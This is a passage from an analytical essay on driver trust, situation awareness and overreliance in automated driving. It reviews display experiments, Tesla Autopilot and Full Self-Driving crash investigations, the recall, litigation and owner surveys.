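People who don't know why an automated car does something may think it is faulty, even when it is doing the right thing. For *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) showed videos to 340 people online. In one video, an automated car stops although the traffic light ahead is green, and after a while an emergency vehicle passes with its siren on. Someone who knows why the car stopped may think it is clever rather than faulty.

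Avetisyan and colleagues wrote explanations to match Endsley's three levels of awareness. When the car stopped for a pedestrian, for example, the perception version was "Running pedestrian detected". The comprehension version added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the projection version also gave a 90% risk of hitting the pedestrian. Some people only read the explanations, others heard them as well, and a control group got none.

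Each of the six videos stopped partway for three SAGAT-style questions. People who received any of the explanations answered more questions correctly than the control group, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three versions. Trust was significantly higher with the comprehension version than with the perception version, the projection version or no explanation. Extra information about the future did not increase trust and may have reduced it.

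People may have taken some answers from the explanations rather than from the traffic. One possible answer in the practice video was "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street", which closely resembles the comprehension explanation in the later video. But copying can't easily explain the whole result, because people who received only the perception explanations should then have done worse on comprehension and projection.

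Mental workload was also higher with the comprehension version than with the perception version or no explanation. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that participants were working out what the explanations meant. That effort would be good for awareness, but the participants had no other task and could watch the whole video. A driver answering a message might not do this.

In all six videos, the car had a good reason for its odd behaviour, so an explanation that makes people trust the car more corrects an opinion that was too low. To test for over-trust, Avetisyan and colleagues would have needed a seventh video in which the car gave an equally fluent explanation for a mistake.

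### Looking less and reacting sooner

Displays of a car's confidence are meant for moments when the car may need help. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers a row of seven bars that showed how well the car could drive itself in snow. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports that these drivers took control faster than drivers without the bars, even though they could spend longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks. It also reports that they trusted the car less.

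Drivers can look at the road less and still react sooner if they look at the right times. Suppose a ten-minute trip has nine clear minutes and one minute of heavy snow, in which the car needs help. Olof drives without the bars and looks at the road 60% of the time throughout. Karin drives with them and looks 50% of the time in clear weather and 95% in snow. Over the whole trip she looks at the road less than he does, 54.5% of the time, but she is much more likely to be looking when the car needs help.

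The bars could also have worked as an early warning. A driver who sees them drop might put down her phone and move her hands to the wheel before she knows what is wrong. She would then take over faster without being any more aware of the traffic.

Kunze and colleagues tested both gaze and awareness in 34 people, who did a search task on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove along a motorway for 20 minutes. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to about 90. One group's display showed an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. At the end, in thick fog, the car approached a stopped vehicle and asked drivers to take over when it was seven seconds from hitting it.

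When the fog thickened, drivers with the heartbeat display spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road and 22 points less on the search task. Drivers without it did not significantly change where they looked. Their trust did not change with the fog either, although they could see the fog through the windscreen. In Lee and See's terms, the heartbeat display improved the resolution of drivers' trust. Part of this effect may come from the introduction to the display, which could have taught drivers that fog affects the car's sensors.

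During a freeze partway through the drive, the heartbeat group also answered more SAGAT questions correctly (*p* = 0.037). That p-value is somewhat too low, because the test treats several answers from one driver as if they came from different people. The takeover results also favored the heartbeat group.

| Average after the takeover request | Without the heartbeat | With the heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
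| Time to first steering or pedal movement | 2.36 seconds | 2.09 seconds |
| Shortest time left before a collision | 1.64 seconds | 2.77 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |

The small difference in reaction time was not significant, but the other two differences were. Drivers with the heartbeat mainly took over better rather than faster, which is what greater awareness should produce.

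### Does an honest car earn more trust or less?

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a simpler display, a schematic face that looked uncertain in unclear situations. When the automation failed, drivers with this display kept a longer time to collision than drivers without it. They also seemed to be more aware of the situation and to know more about the car's fallibility. But unlike Helldin's drivers, they trusted the car more.

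One explanation is that people think better of a car that shows when it is unsure. Another is that the two experiments averaged over different conditions. Suppose that drivers with a display rate their trust at 80 out of 100 in clear weather and 40 in snow, while drivers without one always give 65. If three quarters of the trip is in snow, the display group's average is 50, below the other group's 65. If a quarter is in snow, their average is 70, above it. The drivers' trust is equally well calibrated in both cases.

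Average trust therefore doesn't show whether a display improved calibration. Kunze and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants several times, as the fog changed, how much they trusted the car. Even in clear conditions, the heartbeat group did not trust the car more than the other group did. The researchers had thought it might, because people sometimes trust a machine more when it has human features. They suggest that a heartbeat is too unlike a face to have this effect.

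### The cost of another thing to look at

The heartbeat group solved fewer search tasks than the other group, even when visibility was good, and reported more effort. Drivers particularly disliked having to keep checking the display for changes. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at it, which left less time for the road and the tablet. Not every confidence display, then, gives drivers the spare time that Helldin's drivers had.

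Drivers might also stop checking after a few uneventful weeks. In an experiment by Large and colleagues, cited by Kunze and colleagues, drivers who monitored such a display for a long time missed changes in it. Bainbridge's warning about vigilance applies to the display as much as to the car. Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, describes higher workload and slower decisions as possible drawbacks of telling operators more.

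Kunze and colleagues recommend displays that drivers can notice without looking straight at them. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) takes a related approach and evaluates three designs meant to guide drivers' gaze back to the road when they are doing another task on a head-up display. That would help with perception, but drivers would still have to understand what the car can't handle.

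### Failures that the display does not predict

In the experiment by Kunze and colleagues, the car failed when the heartbeat was fastest, and it asked the driver to take over. Many dangerous failures come without a fast heartbeat or a request to take over. The Volvo in Gothenburg did not detect the bag, so a display based on its sensors would probably have shown nothing unusual. At the roadworks, the old painted lines may be so clear that the software assigns high confidence to the wrong lane.

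An invented example shows how a mostly good display can affect a driver's checking. Suppose a car fails once in 5,000 ten-second stretches. Its display warns of uncertainty 5% of the time, and 80% of the failures happen during those warnings. As before, missing a failure is 10,000 times as bad as the effort of looking.

| Invented example | Share of driving time | Share of failures | Chance of failure in ten seconds | A look pays every |
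|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 100% | 100% | 1 in 5,000 | 5 seconds |
| Display shows a warning | 5% | 80% | About 1 in 310 | 0.3 seconds |
| Display shows no warning | 95% | 20% | About 1 in 24,000 | 24 seconds |

With this display, a driver should watch constantly during a warning and, where the rules allow looking away, can look less often the rest of the time. But one failure in five happens without a warning. A driver who looks every 24 seconds would notice such a failure after 12 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for a driver without a display.

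This is a reasonable trade if the driver knows about the missing fifth. If Olof assumes that the display predicts every failure, he has no reason to look until it shows a warning. He could then know exactly how often the car fails and still trust the display too much. Apparently, none of these three experiments on confidence displays tested a failure that occurred while the display showed high confidence, so they support calibration only for problems that the car can recognise.

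### Boxes around the cars, none around the cones

In *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021) had eighteen people supervise a simulated Level 2 car. Its software recognised cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or traffic cones, and it could not report these blind spots. For one group, a head-up display showed the road ahead with a box around every object the software had recognised, so any object without a box was one it had missed.

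Each drive began with harmless examples of what the system could not handle, such as cones in the next lane, and ended with a real danger. In one drive, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed cones in the driver's own lane, much as the leading Volvo had revealed the bag. In the other, a car pulled out from a side road.

The display improved at least one part of system awareness. After both drives, the group with the boxes had a better understanding that the system could not recognise motorcycles (*p* = 0.0004). They also seemed to know more about its limits with bicycles and other objects, but those differences would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for a questionnaire with 18 questions.

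Their knowledge did not make them intervene faster for the cones (*p* = 0.64) or the car (*p* = 0.56). Some drivers said they had been looking at the display when the danger appeared. The drivers without boxes may also have caught up, because they had seen the harmless examples too and had faced a real danger by the second drive. With so few drivers, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

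The boxes also make it hard to notice what the system has missed. A warning light attracts attention when it comes on, but a driver can detect a missed cone only by noticing that its box is absent. On a busy road, the driver would have to compare every object with the display, which is close to doing the recognition again.

A box can also mislead drivers, because it shows that the software has recognised an object but not whether the car will avoid it. The system could recognise the car from the side road once it pulled out, but the drivers still had to brake. A driver who saw a box appear around that car might reasonably but wrongly have assumed that their own car was about to slow down.

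Yang and colleagues also asked six questions about trust, including whether it was all right to use a smartphone while the system was driving. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of them after either drive. Perhaps the many correct boxes around cars impressed drivers about as much as the missing boxes worried them, but the researchers did not ask how intelligent the system seemed. Drivers may also have seen the missing boxes as a problem only with motorcycles, not with the system as a whole. Lee and See would call this specific trust, and it would be good if drivers also watched out for motorcycles.

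### Showing where the car will go

The drivers who crashed in Gothenburg needed to know what their car would do next. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) tested displays that show this more directly in two online studies, one using a simulation (280 participants) and the other a video of a real road with predictions from a prototype car (238 participants). The displays could show the car's planned path, the paths it predicted for other road users, and how uncertain those predictions were. Colour conveyed uncertainty best. Seeing the car's planned path increased trust, and seeing the predicted paths of others made people feel safer.

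Displaying the car's planned path could correct a driver's wrong prediction of what the car will do, even when the software has missed something. If the line ran straight through the rubbish bag, a driver would have no reason to expect the car to steer around it, but the line alone would not show whether the car was about to brake. At the roadworks, Olof could see the line run into the cones without knowing anything about lane detection.

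The driver would still have to look at the line and the cones at about the same time. A driver who has seen the line follow the lane correctly for months may glance at it as rarely as at the speedometer. In the studies by Colley and colleagues, participants watched videos and had no car to take over, so the increase in trust does not show whether they would have noticed a line that led into an obstacle.

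## Tesla's driver assistance on public roads

Most drivers in the experiments so far spent less than an hour with the car, whereas Tesla owners use their cars' driver assistance for months without a researcher in the car. Tesla sells two such systems. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in its lane, and Full Self-Driving also makes turns, changes lanes and follows a route. Both are Level 2, so the driver has to supervise them at all times.

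Accident investigators recorded what drivers did, and survey researchers asked about trust and feelings of safety. Nobody measured how intelligent these drivers thought their cars were, and only a few interview answers come close to addressing it.

### Nineteen minutes on Autopilot

On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer died when his Tesla Model X hit a barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the drive from the car's logs and the driver's phone. He had set off for work at 8:59 a.m.

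| Time before the crash | What the car did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 28.5 minutes | Left the preschool | Drove towards work |
| 19 minutes | Began its last stretch on Autopilot | Left Autopilot on until the crash |
| 19 to 15 minutes | Showed two warnings to hold the wheel, and followed one with a sound | Had applied no detectable force to the wheel |
| Last 15 minutes | Gave no warnings | Took his hands off several times for more than 10 seconds |
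| Last 11.5 minutes | Stayed on Autopilot | Used as much phone data as an online game needs |
| Last minute | Gave no warnings | Applied no detectable force for 43% of the time |
| 5.9 seconds | Steered left, about 170 metres from the barrier | Did not correct the steering |
| 3.9 seconds | Stopped detecting a car ahead and sped up from 100 km/h | Did not brake |
| 0 seconds | Hit the barrier at 114 km/h | Had neither braked nor steered |

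The car had steered into the wedge of paved ground between the motorway and a left-hand exit. The line on the right of the wedge was worn. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost track of its lane or followed the stronger line on the left, much as the car follows the old lines in Olof's roadworks. Investigators who drove past a few days later could see the lines easily, and two traffic cones stood in front of the barrier. The collision warning and automatic brakes did not activate because Tesla had not designed them to detect such a barrier.

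A crash 11 days earlier had crushed the barrier's protective cushion, and nobody had replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had worked.

### A fault he knew about

The driver knew that Autopilot could fail at this spot. His family and a friend told investigators that it had steered towards the barrier many times. Four days before the crash, he wrote to the friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Investigators found two such events in 15 days of logs, apparently at the same spot. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds.

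He therefore differed from the test-track drivers in Gothenburg, who crashed because they expected their car to act. In the rule *p* × *C* > *c*, *p* is about 0.13 at this junction, based on two failures in 15 days. If missing a failure is again 10,000 times as bad as the effort of a look, the expected harm from not looking was about 1,300 times that effort. Nothing he could have believed about the car, given his message, would have made it sensible to look away there. He may have lost track of how far he had driven, and he may also have trusted himself to catch the next swerve, as he had caught the others.

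The game was in the foreground on his phone when he crashed, though the records don't show whether he was holding the phone. He had played on his way to work on each of the four previous mornings, always with Autopilot on. Autopilot may have made him feel free to play, but the pattern could also be chance. Autopilot was on for more than three quarters of the fatal trip. If that was typical, and he played whether or not it was on, the probability that it would be on all four times would be about one in three (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). People also use phones while driving without automation. In a national survey that the NTSB cites, 9.7% of American drivers were using some type of phone at a typical daylight moment in 2018.

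The board found that the probable cause of the crash was Autopilot's steering error and the driver's failure to respond. It attributed that failure to distraction, likely by the game, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver made it easier for him to become complacent and inattentive.

There is good evidence that the driver was distracted, because the phone records are independent of the crash. The evidence for overreliance is mostly the behaviour that overreliance is supposed to explain, and critics of situation awareness complain about the same circularity. The driver clearly relied on the car for the last six seconds, but it is much less clear that he did so because he thought highly of it, and his message to a friend suggests otherwise.

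The finding about monitoring holds regardless of what the driver believed. The car measured his engagement by the force he applied to the steering wheel. On a motorway, behind another vehicle, it gave the first warning only after three minutes without any force. At 105 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than five kilometres in that time.

The NTSB cited overreliance in three other Autopilot crashes, two of them fatal. In the nonfatal crash, in Culver City in 2018, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla stayed in its lane, sped up and hit the fire engine at 50 kilometres an hour. The Gothenburg researchers set up nearly the same situation with a balloon car.

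### Hazards in plain view

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, looked for a pattern in 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). Investigators set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was inconclusive, Autopilot was not fully on, or Autopilot had nothing to do with the crash.

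In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in these crashes. For 109 of the crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Only eight hazards appeared less than two seconds before impact. In 82% of the 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second.

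NHTSA concluded that these drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving, but braking data don't show where a driver was looking. Many of the Gothenburg drivers watched the obstacle all the way and still responded very late, so their logs would have looked similar. When the hazard was visible for ten seconds, the driver was more likely to have been looking away, because a watching driver would have had plenty of time to realise that the car was not slowing down.

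The sample also contains only crashes. It leaves out drivers who looked up in time and braked, so the figures can't show how often Autopilot users look away. The document gives no matching figures for crashes in which people drove by hand, and some of those drivers also hit things they could have seen.

In a smaller group of crashes, the problem was the driver's awareness of what the system was doing. In 55 cases from the more detailed part of the review, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds later. A driver can fail to notice that the steering is off regardless of how intelligent they think the system is.

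NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier because it combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed automatically. Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering, whatever they think of the car. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", and California's licensing authority later took action over it.

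### A recall by software

In December 2023, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled every car it had sold in the United States with any version of Autopilot. According to a letter from NHTSA, Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a five-part software update. One part offered drivers a setting in which turning the wheel switches off both the automatic steering and the cruise control, so that they are less likely to mistake one mode for another.

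By July 2025, Tesla had updated 2,002,587 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.6%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). That figure counts the cars that received the software and doesn't measure whether drivers became more attentive. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the remedy was adequate, and the opening document lists 20 further crashes of the same kinds. We can't tell whether 20 is a high number without knowing how far people had driven with the new software.

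### When the cameras cannot see

The main question for the US regulator, NHTSA, is whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving detects when its cameras can't see. The system relies entirely on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can blind, and it is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

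On 18 March 2026, the regulator upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can precede a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

These failures are difficult even for a well-calibrated driver. Someone who knows that the cameras work poorly in glare may still wait for a warning, because the car usually gives one. The displays of uncertainty had the same weakness.

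A second inquiry, opened by the regulator in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving and follows 58 reports of traffic offences such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua report reprinted by 新浪汽车 as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

Neither inquiry has measured what drivers believed, and reports of newer crashes give little detail. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a police car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed this. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three further fatal crashes from federal filings and note that redactions limit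 what the public can learn from them.

### A jury divides the blame

The most prominent court case concerns a crash in the Florida Keys on 25 April 2019. The driver of a Model S was using Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 100 kilometres an hour and hit a parked car, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. These details come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese article based on Electrek's reporting.

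Both sides have since argued about the driver's beliefs before a federal appeals court. According to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026), the victims' side says the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the collision. On 9 November 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that the company was asking the court to throw out the verdict.

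The verdict is weak evidence about why the driver looked down. People reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars too. The jury had to decide who should pay, and it could hold Tesla partly responsible for the car's defects as well as for what the driver had been led to expect. The 33% assigned to Tesla is a share of legal responsibility and doesn't measure how much the driver's expectations contributed to the crash.

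### What owners report

Users' own reports about these systems are much less alarming. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) analysed 1,137 responses to an online questionnaire. About a third of the respondents who named their car's make drove a Tesla, and a quarter drove a Toyota. Most respondents (88%) agreed that they monitored the car's performance most of the time, while 5% disagreed. Only 1% reported that they rarely monitored the road, and 1% that they slept while the car was driving.

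Respondents also reported high trust in the car. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.41 for trusting it to keep its speed and distance, and 3.97 for trusting it in general. Most said they trusted the car but still watched it, contrary to the complacency prediction. But more of them reported texting, eating and looking at the landscape with the automation on than when driving by hand, so the attention it freed seems to have gone partly to their surroundings and partly to their phones.

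The 1% figures are probably too low. Before asking the questions, Nordhoff and colleagues told respondents, in a description of partial automation, that their eyes remain on the road, so anyone who reported not watching was admitting to breaking a rule they had just read. Drivers also can't report lapses they didn't notice.

Self-selection adds to the uncertainty. The researchers recruited through Tesla charging stations, owners' clubs, internet forums and Toyota's own staff. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drivers rarely watch the road, and 20% of the attentive drivers answer a questionnaire but only 2% of the inattentive ones do. The researchers would receive 180 answers from attentive drivers and two from inattentive ones. They would report that 1.1% of drivers rarely watch the road, when the true share is 10%. The survey could also overstate inattention, because enthusiasts use the automation more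 and may be more willing to experiment with it.

The driver who died in Mountain View belonged to a Facebook group for Model X owners, the kind of group where researchers look for survey respondents. He knew the system well and had complained about its faults. His wife told investigators that he loved playing games on his phone but never did so while driving. He might well have appeared careful and knowledgeable on a questionnaire.

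If 1% of the drivers of the two million recalled Teslas sometimes slept at the wheel, that would be about 20,000 people. The survey can't support this estimate, since most respondents did not drive a Tesla, but it can't rule it out either.

### "More of a clever thing"

In *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) analysed 103 video interviews with users of Autopilot and the early Beta version of Full Self-Driving. They recruited participants through social media and through other participants. The title quotes one participant, who also reported using Autopilot "too liberally".

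As in Gothenburg, accurate information about the system's limits did not guarantee that people used it properly. Tesla had sent the Beta users an email warning that the software might do the wrong thing at the worst time and that they must not become complacent. The participant quoted in the paper's title even knew that he or she trusted the car too much, so that trust is hard to treat as a simple mistake about what the car can do.

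Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) apparently reused the same interviews in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They searched for passages in which people talked about braking, accelerating or lanes together with safety or trust, then classified whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The car had failed to do so in every passage in which people felt unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 in which they felt safe.

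Some of these drivers felt safe because they were ready to step in. One kept a foot over the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others took the car's odd behaviour as a sign of skill. One called the car a "better driver than I am" on motorway turns. Another described Autopilot's lane changes as "more of a clever thing", because it moved into lanes that did not yet look faster but turned out to be. The driver said this had happened too often to be coincidence.

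That last answer is the clearest statement of perceived intelligence in the evidence from real use. It rests on the same kind of inference Olof made from the merging van, and is just as risky, because picking the faster lane has little to do with recognising a parked fire engine.

The interviews also give some support to the spare-attention prediction. One driver felt safer because Autopilot handled lane keeping, which left more attention for threats further down the road. But the interviewers relied on what drivers told them and did not record anyone's gaze, so nobody knows whether the driver who found the car clever watched the road less than the one who kept a foot over the pedal.

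### Eyes on real roads

Cameras inside the car record where drivers look, so researchers don't have to rely on drivers' own accounts. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied where Tesla drivers looked in everyday driving just before and after they switched Autopilot off. With Autopilot on, the drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving.

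This comparison uses the same driver on the same road within the same minute, so differences between cautious and careless people can't explain the result. But drivers choose when to switch Autopilot off. If they do so because an exit or a difficult stretch is coming up, they would look at the road more anyway. Drivers who steer by hand also have to look ahead to stay in the lane, whatever they think of the automation. The result shows that attention changes when the system is on, but not how much of the change comes from the driver's opinion of it.

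### Safer than a human?

Tesla responds that drivers who supervise its systems crash less. This is plausible, because the car can brake for hazards the driver misses and the driver can correct the car's mistakes, so the two could do better together than either would alone. One interviewed user felt completely safe after Autopilot braked faster than they could have. Even an inattentive driver might be safer than before, if the car prevents more crashes than the inattention causes.

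In a letter to the regulator, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) says that Tesla has repeatedly told the public that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving. Citing a Reuters investigation, the office calls the analysis behind these claims weak and misleading. It also warns that such claims may shape how drivers use the system, though it is harder to show that they do.

According to NHTSA, Tesla typically publishes the distance driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device went off, and largely receives data only on such crashes. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record. Comparing Tesla's figure with one for all police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look more than five times as safe as others, even if they were equally dangerous. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot by the same measure avoids this error, but some severe crashes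 are still missing because a car can't send crash data if it has no mobile signal or has lost its antenna.

The other problem is where people use the system. In an invented example, automation has no effect on safety, and every car crashes once every 10 million kilometres on motorways and once every 2 million in towns.

| Invented example | Motorway | Town | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million km with automation | 90 million km | 10 million km | 9 + 5 = 14 |
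| 100 million km by hand | 30 million km | 70 million km | 3 + 35 = 38 |

Driving with automation appears 2.7 times as safe only because people used it mostly on motorways. A fair comparison would need the same kinds of road, weather, car and driver. Similarly, NHTSA did not rely on a simple crash count to show that Tesla's systems were worse than other makers', because companies differ in how they learn about crashes.

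### Belief, boredom, habit or a weak alarm

A high opinion of the car may have led these drivers to stop paying attention, but of the possible reasons it is the hardest to establish. In interviews, some owners expressed such an opinion, and at least one considered their own trust excessive. The crash files show drivers who reacted too late. But nobody has found out what a driver thought of the car and then recorded where that driver looked.

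Boredom would leave much the same evidence in the crash files. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance applies whether people distrust the machine or admire it, and a driver following another car on a familiar commute has very little to do. Habit fits the Mountain View crash at least as well, since the driver had played the game at about the same time every morning that week. Under either explanation, he could still have remembered what he knew about the barrier. Autopilot may still have mattered, because a driver who had to steer by hand could hardly have kept up the habit.

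Weak monitoring helps to explain why a driver who looks down at a phone is still looking down ten seconds later, though not why he first looked down. It could also strengthen the belief that the car doesn't need him, since he may take several minutes without a warning as confirmation.

The 2023 recall could have helped distinguish between some of these explanations. It changed the warnings and controls in about two million cars but left the driving largely as impressive as before. If the same owners looked away less after the update, the reason would probably be the better monitoring rather than their opinion of the car's driving. To test this, researchers would need video of the drivers from before and after the update, and the drivers' answers about how intelligent the car seemed.
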